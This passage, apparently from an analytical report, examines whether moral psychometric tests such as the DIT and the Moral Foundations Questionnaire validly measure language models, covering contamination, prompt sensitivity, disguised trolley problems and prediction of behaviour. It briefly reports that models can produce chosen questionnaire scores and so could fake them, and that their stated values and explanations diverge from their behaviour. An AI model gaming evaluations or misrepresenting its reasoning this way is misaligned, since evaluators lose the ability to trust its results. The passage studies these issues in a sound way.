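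None of these replies applies to a preference that reverses when the two situations swap places, because the acts, the people harmed and the setting are unchanged. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) classes such a reversal as a failure of completeness, the requirement that a chooser can compare any two options, and counts it separately from cycles. A small shift, such as from 51% to 49%, may only mean that the model has no real preference between the two acts. In Gemini's fifth block, by contrast, the swap reversed nearly the whole ranking, so a tester who had used only one order would have reported one of two nearly opposite rankings as the model's values, depending on the order used.

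## Whether the scores measure moral reasoning

A model's ranking could stay the same under every wording, and contain no cycles, without being a sign of good moral reasoning. To interpret a P-score that way, a tester needs evidence that:

- the test covers the abilities that moral reasoning requires
- the model hasn't memorised the questions or the scoring key
- the score agrees with related tests
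- the score predicts what the model does outside the test.

Researchers have collected evidence of this kind for people who take the Defining Issues Test (DIT), but it doesn't apply to language models. Most of the evidence on models concerns other tests, especially the Moral Foundations Questionnaire.

### What a list of considerations leaves out

Whoever writes a moral dilemma does some of the reasoning in advance. As *Discerning What Matters* points out, writers keep only the details that clearly matter, use loaded verbs such as "steal" and "save", and end the story with a choice. Readers also assume that anything mentioned is relevant. The DIT helps even more, because it prints 12 considerations below each story.

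The same study tested how models do with less help. Six models from 2024 and early 2025 and people without philosophical training answered five questions about each story: which features matter morally, how much weight each deserves, why each matters, what conclusion follows, and what further information would help. In the first experiment, the 12 stories came from published datasets. The second used 12 new stories based on unpublished ones, with less morally loaded language and the relevant features buried among irrelevant details.

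Judges compared the answers in pairs. The table shows the published estimates for the first question, converted into the share of comparisons in which judges would prefer the model's answer to the human one.

| Model | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
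| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from slightly better than the human answers to clearly worse. In the new stories, judges also rated it and Gemini below people at weighing the features, the skill closest to what the DIT measures. None of the models differed significantly from people at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion in those stories. The models were therefore weak mainly at noticing and weighing what mattered, and the DIT doesn't test noticing because it lists the considerations for them.

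The irrelevant details may not explain the whole reversal. Each experiment had its own human answers, which the researchers picked as the best of several. If the second set were better, every model would look worse by comparison. Most of the judges lived in North America in the first experiment but in the UK in the second. GPT-4o helped rewrite the new stories and was also one of the models tested, which may have given it an advantage. Testing the same stories with and without the irrelevant details would show how much those details matter.

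The researchers also expected professional philosophers to score higher than the untrained people on the new stories, but the judges rated the two groups about equally on every question. Perhaps philosophers reason no better than other people about everyday dilemmas, or perhaps the judges couldn't recognise better reasoning. The second explanation would also cast doubt on the judges' ratings of the models.

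*MoReBench* scores models against criteria they can't see, rather than giving them a list of considerations. Experts wrote the criteria, which cover identifying considerations, weighing trade-offs and making usable recommendations. MINT Research Lab reports that models met 77.5% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 41.5% of those about logical reasoning. A P-score cannot capture this difference because it records only which considerations are ranked highest.

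Models' scores on mathematics, coding and science benchmarks did not predict their scores on *MoReBench*, so it seems to measure something other than general ability. The DIT lacks this kind of evidence for models. Its critics have long suspected that it measures verbal ability, and nobody appears to have checked this for language models. But *MoReBench* has the usual weaknesses of rubric scoring, including an advantage for long answers.

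In their survey of 69 papers, Snoswell and colleagues recommend testing models on unfiltered information instead of tidy scenarios. They also object to marking answers against a single "correct" verdict, because reasonable people disagree about morality. They would instead judge models by whether their answers are reasonable and consistent. A ranking test can help assess only consistency.

### Whether models have memorised the test

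A model that has read a questionnaire and its scoring key may reproduce the expected answers. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, looked for signs of this in 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used four questionnaires and five tasks:

- recite an item, given only the questionnaire's name and the item's number
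- fill in a missing keyword in an item
- match an item to the trait it measures
- work out how many points each answer earns
- choose the answer that produces a given score.

The table compares the Moral Foundations Questionnaire with the Big Five Inventory, a well-known personality test. The figures are averages over all the models.

| Task | Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Big Five Inventory | Baseline (moral, personality) |
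|---|---|---|---|
| Recite an item (similarity to the original) | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.30, 0.32 for a general description of the trait |
| Fill in a keyword (success rate) | 35% | 34% | 25%, 16% for models near the bottom |
| Match an item to a trait (F1, maximum 1) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.20 for guessing |
| Work out the points (average error) | 0.70 | 0.41 | 1.94, 1.60 for guessing |
| Produce a given score (average error) | 0.68 | 0.37 | 2.17, 1.73 for guessing |

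Models showed weaker signs of memorisation on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. When they tried to recite its items, their versions resembled the originals less than a general description of each foundation did. Han and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire appears less often online and in research, and note that its main paper has about a third as many citations as the personality test's.

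The models differ widely, which the averages don't show. GPT-5 filled in 81% of the missing keywords in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, so it probably knows much of the text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears to recite the items almost perfectly, with a similarity of 0.95, but it refused 97% of the requests, so its score is based on about three replies.

A model can score highly on the other tasks without memorisation. It can match "Compassion for those who are suffering is the most crucial virtue" to the care foundation by understanding the sentence. Han and colleagues call this matching task a test of "evaluation memorization", but they did not include newly written items for comparison. If models matched new items equally well, that would show comprehension rather than memorisation.

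Models could often produce a specific score when asked. GPT-5 missed its target by only 0.39 points on average on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and hit it every time on the Big Five Inventory. These results show that many models could fake their scores without being asked to, but not that they do.

Han and colleagues did not test the DIT. Its items are harder to find than those of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, although the Heinz story appears in many textbooks. GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat all did at least as well on Tanmay and colleagues' new stories as on the old ones, so there is little sign that memorisation raised the early DIT scores. But the new stories may have been easier.

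### The trolley problem in disguise

Researchers can also look for memorisation by disguising a famous dilemma. In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models three versions of the trolley problem, in which turning a runaway trolley kills one worker and saves five. In the first version, they asked whether turning the trolley is morally permissible. In the second, they asked the model to choose between turning it and doing nothing.

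The third version moves the problem to an airport with one runway. An air traffic controller has given a light aircraft, with only its pilot on board, permission for an emergency landing. A plane carrying five people then needs to land too. The controller can do nothing, or withdraw the permission and let the light aircraft crash.

The table gives the share of answers in favour of saving the five for some of the models.

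| Model | Is it permissible? | Trolley choice | Airport choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 100% | 75.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Aya-23 35B | 2.8% | 30.4% | 100% |

The results for GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B are consistent with memorisation. Both models always chose to save the five workers in the familiar story but did so less often in the airport version. Aya-23 did the reverse, which memorising the usual answer doesn't explain. Schelb and colleagues found that only Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B answered consistently across all three versions.

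Some of the changes are defensible. The controller has already promised the runway to the light aircraft, so saving the five means breaking a promise, whereas the trolley driver has promised the single worker nothing. A careful reasoner could treat the two cases differently. A model can also call an action permissible and then not take it without contradicting itself, because permission isn't a duty. Qwen 2.5 7B's answers are harder to defend, because it usually judged turning the trolley impermissible but always chose to turn it.

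Newly written dilemmas partly solve the problem of memorisation, because a model can't have memorised an unpublished story or its scoring key. But it may still recognise a familiar type of problem, and it can still pick out the considerations that sound most principled. New stories also have no human norms, and their writers have to decide for themselves which stage each item represents. Once published, a story can end up in the training data of later models, so testers have to keep their stories private or keep writing new ones.

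### Whether related tests agree

If two tests measure the same moral priorities, a model's results on one should match its results on the other. In 2024, Nunes and colleagues compared the abstract values of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 with the models' judgements of specific violations. MINT Research Lab reports that the values and judgements did not match for either model. But *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* gives nearly the opposite account, describing the study as finding reasonable validity but low reliability.

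Newer models show a similar gap between their stated values and their choices, but forcing them to take a side may cause some of it. In Mahajan and colleagues' 2026 study, many models' stated values matched their choices better when the models could answer the abstract questions neutrally.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* compared 17 models' scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire with their scores on questionnaires about sexism and racism. It checked whether the scores were linked in three ways that earlier studies had found in people.

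| Link | Expected in people | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Racism and sexism | Moderate positive | 0.47 |
| Respect for authority and "benevolent" sexism (such as the belief that men should protect women) | Weak to moderate positive | 0.43 |
| Fairness and hostile sexism | Weak negative | −0.37 |

All three links went in the expected direction, and the researchers conclude that the relationships found in people also hold in models. But with 17 models, a correlation has to reach almost 0.5 to be statistically significant, and none of the three does. The models also aren't independent, because 14 of them come from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Gemini families. The results are encouraging but too uncertain to show that the questionnaires measure the same attitudes in models as in people.

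### Whether scores predict behaviour

The same study provides the most direct evidence on whether a moral test predicts what a model does elsewhere. The researchers first checked how often answers stayed the same after they changed the questionnaires in three ways. Averaging their published figures over the 17 models gives these results:

| Change | Sexism | Racism | Moral foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
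| Reworded the items | 57% | 62% | 63% |
| Reversed the order of the answers | 65% | 62% | 58% |
| Ended the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon | 92% | 89% | 88% |

The researchers call the results for rewording acceptable and those for reversed answers poor, even though the percentages are similar. They had given the original and reworded items to 144 people, who changed many of their answers too. But reversing the answers doesn't alter what they mean, so the researchers expected almost no change. In these percentages, a one-step move on a six-point scale counts as much as a move from one end to the other.

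They then compared the scores with behaviour. For morality, the models gave advice on 227 dilemmas, some from an existing dataset and some adapted from Reddit posts. In one, an employee must decide whether to tell her colleagues about an event her boss has excluded them from. Advising her to keep quiet counts as support for authority. GPT-4o classified each piece of advice by the action it supported, and its labels matched human labels for 88% of a sample of 100.

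A model that scores high on authority in the questionnaire should give more advice that reflects that value. Across 16 models, the correlations between questionnaire scores and advice were weak or negative for all five moral foundations. The researchers conclude that these tests, in their original form, may not be suitable for language models.

This result also depends on how well the advice task measures behaviour. All 16 models gave similar advice. Their fairness scores, for example, ranged only from 0.59 to 0.71, a difference of about five dilemmas out of 43. When models differ so little, their order would be hard to predict even with a good questionnaire.

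Some of the scoring is also questionable. In one dilemma, an employee can report a colleague's poor work to a manager. Not reporting counts against loyalty to the group, although many people would call it loyal to the colleague. In another, confronting a friend about her body odour counts as support for purity, but someone might recommend it out of kindness. Advice that favours neither action earns no credit, so a model that often answers "it depends" will score low on every foundation.

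The racism test provides better evidence of a mismatch, because the models' behaviour varied much more. The models recommended neighbourhoods to people who said they were white or Black, and the researchers compared the areas' incomes, rents, unemployment and similar indicators. The gap in favour of white people ranged from almost nothing for Gemma 3 1B to 3.21 points for Qwen 2.5 72B. Larger models tended to look less racist on the questionnaire, but the neighbourhoods they recommended to white and Black people were more unequal.

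Differences in what the models have learned may explain part of this pattern. A very small model may not have learned which neighbourhoods are wealthy, so it can't direct white people towards them even if its training data contain that bias. A larger model has learned more about both the cities and the acceptable answers to a racism questionnaire. Even so, the questionnaire is unreliable as a safety check, because someone who chose the model with the least racist answers could end up with one of the models that treated users most unequally.

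The researchers suggest that blunt questions about sensitive topics trigger a model's safety training, while an ordinary request for a letter or advice may not. A DIT item is less blunt than "Women are too easily offended", but a model can still classify the story as a test. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) also reports a mismatch between models' answers about themselves and their behaviour.

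None of these studies used the DIT, so they don't show that a P-score fails to predict behaviour. Researchers could test this directly by giving many models the DIT and then recording their choices in realistic tasks, such as handling a customer's complaint when company policy would produce an unfair result. They would also need to check whether the P-score predicted those choices better than model size or general ability.

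### Moral performance and moral competence

Haas and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, the ability to produce them based on the considerations that make them appropriate. A model shows competence if it tells Heinz to steal the drug because a life is at stake, but only performance if it does so because most of its training texts give that advice.

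The distinction between predicting people's answers and being competent matters most in unfamiliar cases. *Discerning What Matters* draws a comparison with mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would reproduce their common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and so would not be competent. The paper also cites a 2022 study by Albrecht and colleagues, in which models did better than people on ethics datasets but reversed their verdicts after rewording that left the moral content unchanged.

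A DIT ranking seems closer to competence than a verdict does, because the model ranks considerations instead of choosing an action, but the ranking is still a kind of performance. A model could put the right to life first because it bears on Heinz's decision, or because that phrase usually comes first in moral writing. Asking the model to explain its ranking doesn't settle which reason is right, since some models give principled explanations that don't fit their choices.

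Changing the facts of a story would provide better evidence. Suppose a tester adds that the drug has no effect on the wife's disease and that Heinz knows this. The right to life no longer supports stealing it, so a competent model should move that item down its ranking. If the tester instead changes an irrelevant fact, such as the colour of the druggist's shop, the ranking should stay the same. A model that passed both checks across many stories would be responding to the considerations themselves, at least in cases like those. The standard DIT can't show this because the facts of each story are fixed.

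### Whether human tests apply to models at all

Some critics think researchers should not give language models human psychological tests, even improved versions, because the traits these tests measure may not exist in a model. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* cites two studies in which models' answers to personality tests formed arbitrary groups that did not match the human ones. The DIT's grouping of items into schemas could also fail to match the pattern of models' answers.

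It is also unclear whether a model should count as one individual or as a population of possible characters. One study treated each model as a population by assigning it characters, and found a personality test reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models. But the result may depend on the characters the researchers chose.

Researchers who use these tests point out that the tests rest on established theories and are standardised, so different teams can compare results. Schelb and colleagues cite Jen-tse Huang and colleagues, who found psychological scales generally suitable for the large models they tested. Defenders can also drop the claim that the scores measure inner traits. A high P-score would then mean only that a model tends to rank principles and rights above other considerations.

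Treating the scores as descriptions of behaviour answers the objection that models have no moral character to measure, but a description of behaviour on five stories is useful only if it also holds for other stories and tasks. Questionnaire scores are only weakly linked to the advice models give, which is a bigger problem for this defence than the debate about inner traits. A defender could still use the score to describe a model's answers to the test itself, but that is a much smaller claim.

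*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* proposes keeping the psychological theories, which help testers decide what to cover, but replacing abstract questions with tasks close to a model's real use. For the DIT, this could mean keeping the three schemas but placing the considerations in emails, company policies and customer requests instead of listing them under a story.

### Whether a higher stage means better reasoning

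Higher scores show that a model reasons better only if Kohlberg was right that post-conventional reasoning is better than reasoning from rules or relationships. This would be true even of a test that predicted behaviour perfectly.

One argument for the claim is that principles can explain what rules take for granted. Someone who appeals to rights can explain why most laws deserve respect and why an unjust law should change, but someone who appeals only to the law can't explain why it should change. There is also evidence that people tend to prefer the highest stage they can understand, which suggests that those who understand both kinds of argument find the higher one more convincing.

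The evidence from people is weaker when applied to models. When people come to prefer an argument after learning to understand it, that may be a sign that the argument is better, but a model doesn't progress from one stage to the next as a child does. It learns from texts that reflect every stage of moral reasoning, and its developers then train it to give answers that people approve of. A model may also understand the principled items and still rank them low, like the conservatives in Emler's objection.

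The order of the stages can also fail in particular cases. Suppose a tax official is deciding whether to cancel a friend's fine, and has two considerations to rank:

- Would it undermine the tax system if officials made exceptions for their friends? (Stage 4)
- Does a person's right to property limit the government's power to tax? (Stage 5)

The first question is clearly more relevant to the decision. But a model that ranked it first would earn no post-conventional points for it, while a model that ranked the second question first would earn four. Such cases could plausibly average out over the whole test if they are rare, but the DIT-2 has only five stories. A low score on a single story, such as the Prisoner story, may show only that the model found the rules more relevant there.

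Moral philosophers also disagree about which kinds of consideration should come first. Some traditions treat loyalty to family or respect for custom as central to a good life, and many reasons drawn from these traditions would count as conventional or personal on the DIT. *MoReBench* includes a separate set of 150 examples that test whether models can reason within each of five ethical theories, without ranking the theories. Models did best with certain theories, including a form of utilitarianism and Kant's ethics of duty. Both theories are based on general principles, so models that favour them may also tend to choose post-conventional items. A high P-score could then reflect a philosophical leaning acquired in training.

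Some rankings are better than others, even though these traditions disagree. In the famine story, hardly anyone could defend ranking the recipe for tree-bark soup above the family's survival. A scorer could mark down rankings like that without deciding whether rights matter more than loyalty. This kind of test wouldn't need an order of stages, but most current models would probably pass it, so it would reveal few differences between them.
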